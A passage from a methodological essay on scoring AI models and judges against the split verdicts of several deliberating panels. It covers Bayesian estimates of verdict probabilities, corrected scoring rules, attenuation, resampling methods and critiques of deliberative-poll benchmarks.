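The posterior mean is also the probability that the next panel will answer "permissible". If the panels are independent, four "permissible" verdicts out of five give an 89 percent probability that π is above one half, so "permissible" is probably the more common verdict among such panels. But π could easily be 0.5 or 0.9, and a model that states probabilities should give very different answers in those two cases.

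The first row applies to most benchmarks, which have one verdict per question. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one expert's answer may not be the answer all experts would give. When an adjudicator settles a disagreement between two doctors, a different adjudicator might side with the other doctor, so the paper recommends treating the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion. In simulations from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), decisions based on a single rating per item differed on 30 percent of items from decisions based on the whole population's ratings.

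### More than two verdicts

Panels may have other options, such as "permissible if the patient asks", or they may fail to agree. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* reports on 15 New Zealanders who deliberated about whether to change the law. They did not reach a unanimous decision, and their views became firmer and more polarised. If a protocol requires unanimity, the distribution needs a category for "no agreement". Leaving out panels that fail to agree would limit the estimate to panels that reach a verdict.

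Neutral answers can matter just as much. Mushkani asked Montréal residents to compare an image generator's output before and after researchers tuned it to local preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, residents preferred the tuned version 33 percent of the time and the original 14 percent, and chose "neutral" 52 percent of the time. Without the neutral answers, the tuned version would appear to win 70 percent of the time.

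The *Dirichlet distribution* extends the beta distribution to several categories. Suppose three panels answer "permissible", two answer "permissible if the patient asks", and none answers "impermissible". Adding one panel to each category gives 4, 3 and 1 out of 8, so the estimated probabilities are 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. The 95 percent interval for "impermissible" runs from 0.004 to 0.41, so a verdict may not be rare even if none of the five panels returned it.

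Adding a whole panel to each category is a strong assumption when there are many categories. With ten categories and the same five verdicts, the eight categories that no panel chose would together receive 8/15 of the probability, or 53 percent. Adding a tenth of a panel to each category reduces this to 0.8/6, or 13 percent. The Dirichlet distribution also does not account for any order among the categories, so a verdict of "permissible if the patient asks" counts no more towards "permissible" than towards "impermissible".

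### Pooling across questions

A uniform prior is a poor description of a benchmark where panels approve some answers almost always and others almost never. If the benchmark has many questions, the evaluator can estimate a better prior from the verdicts themselves. A *beta-binomial model* assumes that each question's π comes from a common beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *y* of *k* panels have answered "permissible", the estimate for that question is

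(*a* + *y*) / (*a* + *b* + *k*).

The average of π over all questions is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the panel reliability is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Low reliability therefore means a large *a* + *b*, which pulls each question's estimate strongly towards the average. Estimating the reliability requires two or more panels for at least some questions.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment described earlier, committees accepted 22.7 percent of papers, and their verdicts had a reliability of 0.35, so *a* + *b* = 1/0.35 − 1 = 1.86 and *a* = 0.42. If one committee accepts a paper, the estimated probability that another would accept it is 1.42/2.86, or 0.50. If one committee rejects it, the estimated probability is 0.42/2.86, or 0.15. A uniform prior would give 0.67 and 0.33, both much too high for a conference that rejects most papers.

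*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites similar evidence for pooling. Models of individual annotators best balanced flexibility and generalisation when they treated each annotator's parameters as draws from a shared population.

Pooling can also produce badly wrong estimates for unusual questions, which may well be the ones the evaluator cares about most. Suppose a benchmark consists mostly of harmless requests, so the fitted prior has *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, with an average π of 0.9. If all five panels answer "impermissible" on one question, the pooled estimate of the probability that the next panel will answer "permissible" is still 9/15 = 0.6.

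The fitted prior hardly allows for such a question. It puts the probability of all five verdicts being "impermissible" at only 1 in 2,000. An evaluator can discover this by checking the pooled model against each question's verdicts. A prior that mixes two kinds of question works better. If the prior assumes that 5 percent of questions come from a second beta distribution, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the estimate for the unusual question falls from 0.6 to 0.07. If the evaluator knows in advance which questions are likely to differ, pooling them separately is simpler. In either case, publishing the raw counts lets readers see how far pooling has moved an estimate.

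### Scoring a stated probability

Let *q* be the model's stated probability that a panel would answer "permissible". A natural measure of its error is (*q* − π)². Since π is unknown, the obvious substitute is the observed share *s*, but (*q* − *s*)² is too large on average. The observed share varies around π with a variance of π(1 − π)/*k*, so the average of (*q* − *s*)² over many sets of *k* panels is

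(*q* − π)² + π(1 − π)/*k*.

Even a model that states π exactly appears to make errors. We can estimate the extra term from the verdicts. On average, *s*(1 − *s*) is smaller than π(1 − π) by a factor of (*k* − 1)/*k*, so dividing it by *k* − 1 instead of *k* makes up the difference:

corrected error = (*q* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*k* − 1).

With four "permissible" verdicts out of five, *s* is 0.8 and the correction is 0.16/4 = 0.04.

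| Model's stated probability | Squared gap | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |

A corrected error of zero does not show that the model is right. The models that state 0.6 and 1.0 both score zero, although the dissenting panel rules out 1.0. For a single question, the corrected error is mostly noise. If π is 0.7 and the model states 0.6, its true error is 0.01, but the corrected error has a standard deviation of 0.08 over repeated sets of five panels. The corrected error is still correct on average, and its noise shrinks as the evaluator averages over more questions. Negative values must stay in the average, as with negative variance estimates.

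Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) derived this correction in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* for medical images labelled by several experts, and called the uncorrected estimate "severely biased". They tested it on a simulated model whose predictions always equalled the true probabilities, with two or five labels per image and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared gap for such a model should be zero, but without the correction it averages 0.083 with two labels and 0.033 with five. The correction requires at least two labels per image, which here means at least two panels per question.

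*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) still uses the uncorrected measure, which it calls the "Soft Brier Score", and sums the squared gaps over all categories. The correction is likewise a sum, with one term for each category. It does not depend on the model's answers, so it cancels out when two models are compared on the same questions. It does matter for claims about how close a model comes to human panels, and for comparisons between benchmarks with different numbers of panels.

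Squared error is a *proper* score, meaning that a model scores best on average by stating the true probability, but the absolute gap between *q* and *s* is not. If π is 0.7 and each question has one panel, a model that states 0.7 has an average gap of 0.42, while one that states 1.0 has an average gap of 0.30. With five panels, stating 0.8 gives the smallest average gap. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted human disagreement about irony, sarcasm and similar judgments. The competition used the sum of absolute gaps, known as the *Manhattan distance*, for two of its four data sets, where items typically had about four or five annotators, few enough for this distortion to occur.

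For the other two data sets, which had ordered rating scales, the competition used the *Wasserstein distance*, which multiplies misplaced probability by how far it would have to move. If every panel answers "permissible", predicting "impermissible" gives twice the Wasserstein distance of predicting the intermediate verdict, but the same Manhattan distance. An evaluator can keep both the order and the correction by turning the scale into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the verdict at least this strict?", and adding up the corrected errors for each.

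The number of panels needed depends partly on which score is used. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the cheapest way to compare models reliably when human raters disagree. The best design almost always had more than ten responses per item, and measures more sensitive to the full distribution gained most from extra responses. Those responses came from individuals, and ten panels per question would cost far more. The corrected squared error is still unbiased with only two panels per question.

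### Verdicts that no panel returned

Another common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The divergence of a distribution *p* from a distribution *r* is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over all categories. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, and either order causes problems when there are few panels.

Suppose five panels all answer "permissible" and a model gives that answer a probability of 0.9. If the model's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the sum includes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. But if π, the true probability that a panel answers "permissible", is 0.9, all five panels will give that answer 59 percent of the time, so a model with the right probability would usually get the worst possible score.

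Putting the panels' distribution first avoids this, because a verdict that no panel returned then has a weight of zero. The divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. But a model that states 1.0 gets a perfect score if every panel agrees and an infinite one if a single panel dissents. Unlike squared error, this divergence also has no exact correction for small numbers of panels. For comparing models, it is equivalent to the *log loss*, the average of −ln of the probability that the model gave to each observed verdict. Log loss is proper and works with few panels, as long as no model states exactly 0 or 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses both log loss and the squared score to compare models with the full distribution of annotators' answers.

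Adding a small amount to each category makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the amount added. In the example, with the model's distribution first, adding one panel to each category gives a divergence of 0.008, and adding a hundredth of a panel gives 0.30.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxic comments and found that the order in which two distributions are compared can change which model an evaluator selects. In one analysis, the top model was Claude Sonnet 3.5 in one order and Mistral Small in the other. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched human raters' decisions on 61 percent of comments, and Mistral Small matched them on 6 percent. Under different assumptions about what the human ratings meant, Mistral Small was the better choice. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average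 of the two and gives the same result in either order.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared models using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between 0 and 1, and had 100 annotations per item. With only five panels, this distance is biased. If all five agree, a model that gives their verdict a probability of 0.9 is at a distance of 0.23, even if π, the true probability that a panel reaches that verdict, is 0.9.

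### Distribution or single verdict

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people genuinely disagree, the distribution of their answers is the ground truth. If four of five panels answer "permissible" and the evaluator records only that verdict, a model that gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8 scores worse than one that gives it 1.0, even though 0.8 matches the panels' split. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes the same objection to medical benchmarks, where single labels favour models that match the labels over models that express realistic uncertainty.

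Single labels also limit how well even an expert can score. Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists with the majority label of five others on chest X-rays. The three matched the label about 95 percent of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63 percent of the time when the five split three to two, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

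The opposing view is that labels are imperfect readings of a single truth. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) assumes this and shows that neither averaging labels nor taking a majority vote generally removes the bias that annotators' errors cause. Suppose a patient does not have a disease, but 30 percent of panels would wrongly diagnose it. Scoring against the verdict distribution would then penalise a model that correctly states a probability of zero and reward one that reproduces the panels' mistakes. A distribution can still be useful if it describes uncertainty about the truth. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) converts dermatologists' rankings of possible diagnoses into a "plausibility" for each one, which is not the same as the share of panels that would choose that diagnosis.

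Which view is right depends on the question, and the data can sometimes help show which. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a test of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or as if people differed systematically in how they interpret it. It applies the test to a data set described by Leonardelli and colleagues, in which four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. Panel organisers could similarly have each panel read the others' reasons once every verdict is on record. The split was an error if the dissenting panel withdraws its verdict after learning that it misread the case, but the distribution is the better description if all the panels accept each other's reasons as legitimate.

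*Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* describes an influential tradition in the theory of argument that makes consensus the goal of arguing, partly because people need to coordinate what they do. Defenders of a single verdict can appeal to this goal, and it is a good reason to ask each panel for one answer. But panels that each reach consensus can still disagree with each other. If one panel agrees on "permissible" and another on "impermissible", the evaluator still has two answers.

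A deployed chatbot must either tell the patient or not. If 80 percent of panels would approve of telling the patient, a chatbot that always does so matches the next panel's verdict 80 percent of the time. One that tells a random 80 percent of patients matches it only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The verdict distribution is therefore a suitable target for a model's stated probabilities, but not for how often it should take each action.

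The distribution can still help to choose the chatbot's action. Suppose a review panel will judge the decision later, and giving an answer the panel condemns is four times as bad as refusing unnecessarily. The chatbot should answer only if the probability of approval is above 0.8. The estimate is 0.71, so it should refuse, even though four of the five panels answered "permissible". An evaluator who kept only the majority label could not have calculated this.

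Some splits also come from the answer format. Guerdan and colleagues show that forcing raters to choose one option hides cases where they found more than one reasonable. Five panels might split because they disagree, or because each thought both answers were defensible and had to pick one. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the verdicts alone unless panels are allowed to answer "either is acceptable."

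### Recording dissent and reasons

A verdict distribution does not show disagreement inside panels. Five panels that each vote seven to five for "permissible" produce the same distribution as five that vote for it unanimously. The distribution also omits the reasons for the votes. Gordon and colleagues argue that decision-makers usually need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. Their system returns one verdict, the share of juries that reached it, and each juror's vote.

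*DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge drama scripts, keeps a record of this kind. Five people independently compared 135 pairs of texts, and at least four agreed on 114 of them. For the other 21, the benchmark keeps all the votes and reasons instead of assigning a single label. The raters also gave their confidence and quoted a line as evidence. Later interpretations go into a separate file, so they never alter the original judgments.

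Mushkani proposes applying the idea to deliberating groups in Montréal. A public "value register" would record their reasons and remaining disagreements, and separate criteria that can serve as benchmarks from those still contested. For contested criteria, the city would publish separate results and document the disagreement instead of reporting a single average.

For the five panels that considered the chatbot, such a record might look like this.

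| Panel | Verdict | Final vote | Main reason | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permissible | 12–0 | Patients have a right to know | None |
| 2 | Permissible | 7–5 | The patient had asked | Some patients cannot interpret the figure alone |
| 3 | Permissible | 8–4 | The patient had asked | A doctor should be present |
| 4 | Permissible | 11–1 | Patients have a right to know | The figure may be out of date |
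| 5 | Impermissible | 9–3 | The patient had not asked | Patients have a right to know |

Panels 2, 3 and 5 may agree that the chatbot should give the figure only when a patient asks for it. They returned different verdicts because the question left out whether the patient had asked, and they made different assumptions about it. The estimate of 0.71 therefore mixes answers to two questions. The evaluator could write a separate question for each situation and convene new panels, which might agree much more often on both.

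A facilitator who writes up a panel's reasons afterwards may leave out an awkward objection. It is safer to have dissenting members write their own reasons and to have the whole panel check the summary before leaving.

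## Scoring and comparing models against uncertain verdicts

Many evaluations give each question one label and report how often a model matches it. When a single panel supplied the label, the panel causes some of the mismatches. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and call the one that most panels would return the *usual verdict*. Suppose also that the panel returned the other verdict on 15 percent of questions, and that a model gives the usual verdict on 90 percent. The model matches the label when both give the usual verdict, with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or when both give the other one, with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Its expected score is therefore 78 percent.

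### Accuracy against a noisy label

Let *a* be the model's accuracy against the usual verdicts and *e* the share of labels that depart from them. If the model's mistakes and the panel's departures are independent, then

expected score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *a*.

If a single panel departs from the usual verdict 15 percent of the time (*e* = 0.15), a perfect model scores 85 percent, and every gap between two models shrinks by 30 percent. Taking the majority verdict of three panels per question lowers the departure rate to 6 percent.

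| Accuracy against usual verdicts | Expected score, one panel | Expected score, majority of three panels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 90% | 78% | 85% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Smaller gaps are harder to detect. Suppose two models with accuracies of 90 and 85 percent answer 400 questions and differ on 60 of them. Against the usual verdicts, the expected gap is 5 points with a standard error of 1.9. Against one panel's labels, the expected gap is only 3.5 points, but the standard error is still 1.9 because the models differ on the same 60 questions. The chance that the worse model comes out ahead rises from 0.5 to 3.5 percent. To make up for the smaller gap, the evaluator would need about twice as many questions (1/0.7²).

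Duplicating some questions gives an estimate of *e*. If *e* is the same on every question, two independent panels disagree at a rate of *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), so

*e* = [1 − √(1 − 2*d*)] / 2.

For a disagreement rate of 25.5 percent, the formula gives an *e* of 0.15. When questions differ in difficulty, as real ones do, the formula underestimates the average *e*. If half the questions have an *e* of zero and half have 0.3, panels disagree on 21 percent of them, and the formula gives 0.12 instead of the true average of 0.15. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of papers, so the average *e* was at least about 0.13. A model that always predicted the usual decision would therefore match a single committee at most 87 percent of the time. A model that scores well above this ceiling may have learned the habits of one panel, for instance because its training data included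 that panel's other verdicts.

With enough money for 600 discussions, an evaluator could label 600 questions once or 200 questions three times. For the two models above, the expected gap is 2.2 standard errors with 600 single labels and 1.6 with 200 majority labels. Dorner and Hardt prove more generally, in *Don't Label Twice*, that the best way to identify the better of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two labels) on a fixed budget is to label as many items as possible once each. For panels, this means convening a new panel for each question. Single labels also leave *e* unknown, so an evaluator should still give some questions to a second panel.

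### Mistakes on the same questions

Models often make mistakes on the questions that divide panels, so the independence assumption can fail. Suppose all panels agree on 62.5 percent of questions, and on the rest a single panel departs from the usual verdict 40 percent of the time. The average departure rate across all questions is again 15 percent.

| Model | Accuracy against usual verdicts | Expected score, one panel |
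|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 85% |
| Makes mistakes only on contested questions | 90% | 83% |
| Makes mistakes only on clear questions | 94% | 79% |

A mistake on a clear question always lowers a model's score by one point. On a contested question, the usual verdict matches the label 60 percent of the time and the other verdict 40 percent, so a mistake lowers the score by only 0.2 points on average. The scores therefore rank the last two models in the opposite order from their accuracy, and adding questions will only make that ranking look more certain.

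The scores still show how often each model would match a randomly chosen panel. That is useful to a hospital whose single committee will review the model's advice. An evaluator who wants to know which model more often gives the most common verdict among panels needs verdicts from several panels on the contested questions.

With more than two possible verdicts, how much the gaps between models shrink also depends on which wrong verdicts the models and panels choose. If both spread their errors evenly over three wrong verdicts, the gaps shrink by 20 percent instead of 30, because a mistaken model seldom picks the same wrong verdict as the panel.

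### Correlation with a reference score

When verdicts are numerical, evaluators often report the correlation between a model's ratings and the reference scores. Let *X* be the model's rating of a question, *T* the target value, and *Y* = *T* + *E* the reference score, where *E* is the error due to the choice of panel. If *E* is unrelated to both *X* and *T*, it adds nothing to the covariance, so *X* has the same covariance with *Y* as with *T*. But *Y* varies more than *T*, and the share of its variance that comes from *T* is the panel reliability *R*. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

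correlation of *X* with *Y* = correlation of *X* with *T* × √*R*.

This reduction is called *attenuation*. *R* is the consistency coefficient if the same panels judge every question, but it must count leniency as error if each question has its own panels. The table uses the reliabilities from the earlier example and a model whose ratings correlate at 0.8 with the target values.

| Reference scores | Reliability | Expected correlation |
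|---|---|---|
| One panel judges every question | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Each question has its own panel | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mean of three panels that judge every question | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Even a model that reproduced every target value would have a correlation of only 0.79 with one panel's verdicts. Dividing the observed correlation by √*R* corrects for this attenuation and turns 0.63 back into 0.8.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of *R*. With three panels and 20 questions, the consistency interval was 0.38 to 0.81, so the corrected value of an observed correlation of 0.63 could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.02, and a correlation above 1 is impossible. If the benchmark contains only questions of similar quality, the estimate of *R* may be close to zero and the corrected value very large. Using the agreement among members of one panel after discussion can instead overestimate *R*. That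 agreement may be close to 1, in which case the correction changes the correlation very little.

The correction also assumes that the model does not share the panels' errors. If the model and all the panels read the same briefing, and it exaggerates a drug's side effects, they will all rate answers about that drug too harshly, which raises the observed correlation. Dividing by √*R* then raises it further.

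Models scored against the same labels all have the same *R*, so correcting for it does not change their ranking. The correction also does not make a result more significant, because it divides the correlation and both ends of its confidence interval by √*R*. A hospital with one committee will find the uncorrected correlation more useful, because its committee will be as noisy as the panels.

### What more questions cannot fix

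In a crossed design, an average over many questions can look more precise than it is, because the same panels' leniency affects all of them. With the leniency variance of 0.525 and remainder variance of 1.5 from the earlier example, three panels and 20 questions give the average reference score a variance from panel sampling of

0.525/3 + 1.5/60 = 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.2.

Only the second part falls as questions are added. Going from 20 questions to 2,000 almost eliminates it, but the standard error only drops from 0.45 to 0.42. Suppose a model's ratings average one point above the panels'. Three panels leave two degrees of freedom, so with 20 questions the 95 percent interval for the difference is 1 ± 1.9. This interval includes zero, so the model may be more lenient than these three panels but not than panels in general.

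Comparing two models against the same panels can remove the problem, depending on the score.

| Comparison of models A and B | Does the panels' leniency cancel? |
|---|---|
| Average of rating minus reference score | Yes |
| Correlation with the reference scores | Yes |
| Mean squared error | Only if A and B have the same average rating |
| Agreement with accept-or-reject verdicts | Roughly, if A and B accept equally many answers |
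| Grades that the panels give to A's and B's own answers | Yes, but a panel's taste for one model's style does not |
| A scored against some panels, B against others | No |

In the first row, the reference score cancels, because (*a* − *y*) − (*b* − *y*) = *a* − *b*. Panels are then needed only to decide whether the higher or lower average is better.

For squared errors, (*a* − *y*)² − (*b* − *y*)² equals *a*² − *b*² − 2*y*(*a* − *b*), which still contains *y*. If the panels are lenient by *p*, the difference between the models' mean squared errors changes by 2*p* times the gap between their average ratings. Suppose A's ratings average one point higher than B's, and the three panels' combined leniency is one standard deviation, or 0.42 points, above the norm. A's mean squared error then falls by 0.84 squared points relative to B's, whether there are 20 questions or 2,000.

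When panels grade models directly, their tastes can affect the scores on every question. One panel may like A's short answers, while another may prefer B's long explanations. If panels' average preference for A over B has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, using three panels leaves a standard error of at least 0.35 points in the comparison. A variance analysis of the reference scores does not capture this preference, so to estimate it, the evaluator needs several panels that have each graded both models.

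The last row applies when an evaluator tests a new model a year later with new panels. The leniency of both sets of panels then contributes to the error, so the standard error from panel sampling is √(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.63. Scoring the new model against the old reference scores avoids this, unless its developers have trained it on those scores.

### Resampling panels and questions together

Many scores have no simple formula for their standard error, so analysts estimate it by *bootstrapping*. A program draws questions at random with replacement, draws panels in the same way, recalculates the reference scores and the models' results, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results across repetitions estimates the standard error. If the program resamples only the questions, the standard error applies only to the panels that were used.

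In a crossed design, the program must draw panels once per repetition and use that draw for every question. If it drew panels separately for each question, a lenient panel on one question would offset a strict one on another, although the real panels were lenient or strict throughout. In a nested design, the program can draw questions and keep each question's panels attached to it.

Bootstrapping works badly with few panels. Three panels allow only 10 distinct resamples: one contains all three panels, three repeat a single panel three times, and six contain one panel twice and another once. Drawing from *k* panels with replacement reproduces, on average, only (*k* − 1)/*k* of the true variance between panels, so with three panels the bootstrap understates it by a third. It overstates the remaining variance. The table compares the true variance of the average reference score with the average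 bootstrap estimate, again for three panels and 20 questions, but now treating the questions as a sample too.

| Source | True variance | Average bootstrap estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Leniency | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| Remainder | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Total | 0.325 | 0.292 |

The remainder more than doubles because the program resamples each verdict twice, once through its question and once through its panel. The total happens to be only 10 percent too low here, but with 200 questions, leniency would dominate and the total would be about 29 percent too low.

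The bootstrap interval is less reliable than the variance suggests. Analysts often use the middle 95 percent of the bootstrap results as the interval. With three panels and fixed questions, one result in 27 uses the lowest panel three times. That is more than 2.5 percent, so the interval starts at the lowest panel's average, and for the same reason it ends at the highest panel's average. It misses the target value whenever all three panels fall on the same side of it. If verdicts are normally distributed, this happens one time in four, so the interval contains the target value 75 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

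A safer method is to calculate the result separately for each panel, then calculate a confidence interval from the three results, with two degrees of freedom. The interval will be wide, but it will have the right coverage if the results are roughly normal. This method measures the average match with single panels, which is usually lower than the match with the panels' combined verdict.

### Leaving out one panel

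A ranking of models can depend on one unusual panel. To check for this, the evaluator can drop each panel in turn and rank the models again. The entries in this hypothetical example are the percentage of verdicts each model matches.

| Model | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | All panels | Without 1 | Without 2 | Without 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 | 75 | 79 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 81 |
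| B | 75 | 78 | 81 | 78 | 79.5 | 78 | 76.5 |
| C | 66 | 70 | 68 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 68 |

Model C is last in every version, but A's lead over B depends on panel 1. The leave-one-out results also provide a *jackknife* standard error. For A's lead over B, these results are −2, 0.5 and 4.5 points. The analyst adds up their squared distances from their mean, multiplies by (*k* − 1)/*k*, and takes the square root, which gives 3.8 points. For a simple average, this equals the standard error of the three panels' separate results, so it does not have the bootstrap's bias.

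A ranking can stay the same across three panels by chance. A beats C with every panel, by 16, 10 and 7 points, but the 95 percent interval for its lead is −0.4 to 22 points. If two models were equally good, one of them would still win with all three panels 25 percent of the time, and with all six of six panels 3 percent of the time. Checking whether a ranking holds across a few panels is therefore more useful for finding fragile rankings than for confirming solid ones.

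### More items or more raters

Research on individual raters shows how much shared raters can matter. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita et al.) fitted a simulator to real data sets in which several people had labelled each item. The simulator drew human labels and one model's answers from the fitted distribution, and a second model's answers from a noisier version. The study then varied the numbers of items and raters to find the fewest ratings with which a test could identify the better model. It found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough in every data set for at least one metric.

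As mentioned earlier, extra raters helped most with metrics that compare the full range of opinion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) add that extra items help more when the metric is accuracy against the majority label. This second point agrees with Dorner and Hardt's theorem.

That simulator drew each item's ratings independently, as if no rater had judged more than one item. But a strict rater is strict on many items, and a panel can be too. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), replaced the fitted distributions with bootstrapping and compared methods that ignored shared raters with methods that accounted for them.

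One data set contained 107,620 social media comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20. When the program drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to detect a model with 30 percent of its answers randomly altered, for every metric except precision. When it drew whole batches with their raters, the number of ratings needed rose to 2,500 for accuracy and several other metrics, and to 1,000 for the rest.

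The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true ratio could be anywhere from two to ten. Part of the increase may also come from the resampling method. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 yields about 13 different comments, and the repeats add variance even if raters have no consistent habits.

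A second data set gives a cleaner comparison, because all 123 raters had judged all 350 chatbot conversations. With the same total of 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the program ignored shared raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them. When only 20 percent of the worse model's answers were altered, the program needed 25,000 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy if it ignored shared raters, and could not detect it even with 50,000 if it accounted for them. For the F1 score, another measure of correct classification, accounting for shared raters raised the number of ratings needed from 5,000 to 50,000.

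These raters did not deliberate. In a panel study, the members of a batch would also influence each other's ratings of the same item, further reducing the effective number of ratings. An evaluator using the papers' numbers should count each panel as one rater.

### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues built *DeliberationBench* on the premise that a chatbot's influence is less worrying if it resembles that of a Deliberative Poll. They took 36 policy proposals about chatbots and 29 about US politics from four of these polls. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, either about one of 12 topics or, in the control group, about travel. For each proposal, they compared participants' average change of opinion with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p*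 = 0.01), but the control group showed no significant association.

Neither the paper nor its supplement describes an error term for the polls' small groups or for the events. Small groups alone would probably make little difference. At the 2019 America in One Room poll, individual participants moved by about 2 points on the typical policy question, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.5. With 523 independent participants, the standard error of an average shift would be 0.11. If the groups had about 13 members and changes within a group had a correlation of 0.15, the top of the range suggested earlier, the standard error would be 0.18. If the true shifts vary between proposals with a standard deviation of half a point, even this larger error would reduce a correlation by about 6 percent.

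Dependence between proposals is a bigger concern. Three of the political proposals differ only in whether ranked-choice voting would apply to local, state or congressional elections. The same people discussed all three with the same briefing and experts, so a persuasive expert could have moved all three averages together. The paper mentions clustering by topic only for a test of whether opinions became more polarised.

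Suppose the two main *p*-values treat proposals as independent, but shifts on the same topic have a correlation of 0.5 in both the polls and the chatbot experiment. The design effect for an association between two clustered variables is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5, where *m* is the number of proposals per topic. This is about 2 for both sets, which would raise each *p*-value to about 0.09. Combining the two sets would still give a *p*-value of about 0.02. The positive association is plausible, but the evidence may be equivalent to closer to 12 independent observations than 65.

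The control group is less reassuring than it seems, because it included only a quarter of participants. The standard error of its average shifts is about 1.7 times as large as the other participants', which makes an association harder to detect. Testing the difference between the two associations directly would be more informative than noting that one is significant and the other is not.

All the chatbot proposals come from one event, the 2023 Meta Community Forum. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledges having to assume that another random sample would not have changed its mind dramatically differently. Records of who sat in which group, if the organisers shared them, would allow a partial check without a new poll. Splitting the groups at random into two halves and correlating the halves' average shifts across the proposals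 would show how repeatable the shifts are. A correlation of 0.7 between halves would imply a reliability of 0.82 for the full event. That would be an upper limit, because both halves had the same briefing and experts. Measuring the effect of the event itself requires a second event.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the six models changed people's opinions differently and found no significant difference after allowing for multiple tests. This comparison does not use the poll data, so variation between polls cannot affect it. But there were only about 43 conversations per model on each topic, so the test could miss a difference of several tenths of a point between two models on a proposal.

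On polarisation, the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points after conversations with chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. But Goyal and colleagues report that, at the 2022 and 2023 Meta forums, opinions consistently converged among people who only answered the surveys, while they sometimes converged and sometimes diverged among those who deliberated. A fall in spread may therefore come partly from answering the same survey twice. To attribute the contrast to deliberation, the researchers would have to subtract a survey-only control group's change from the polls' figure and the travel group's change from the chatbots' figure. The growth after chatbot conversations did not differ significantly from the travel group's (*p* = 0.07).

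Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest including the benchmark in model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. They do not want developers to aim for a perfect correlation, but they regard one at or below zero as a cause for concern. Attenuation makes false warnings more likely. If a model's true correlation with the polls' target shifts is 0.4, and there are 29 independent proposals and no noise in the polls, the model has about a 1.5 percent chance of a result at or below zero. If the reliability of the poll shifts is 0.6, the chance is about 5 percent, and it is higher if the proposals are not independent. A model card should therefore give an interval computed by resampling topics and including an estimate of the variation between events.

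### The Deliberative Polling Diagnostic

Wali and Tayyab's *Deliberative Polling Diagnostic* tests whether language models can imitate people who change their minds. The researchers gave five models personas based on 526 participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll, asked them survey questions before and after a briefing, and compared the changes in their answers with the changes in the participants' answers. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all the personas. The other four models answered only some of the questions, and three of those models answered for only 100 personas.

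The statistical model behind the comparison with humans has no term for the small groups. The appendix reports an ICC below 0.01, but the clusters there are personas, so this does not rule out influence from the discussion groups. The data also could not support an event term because, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab, the poll was a single long weekend in Dallas with one briefing booklet. *DeliberationBench* takes its tax and benefit proposals from the same weekend, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

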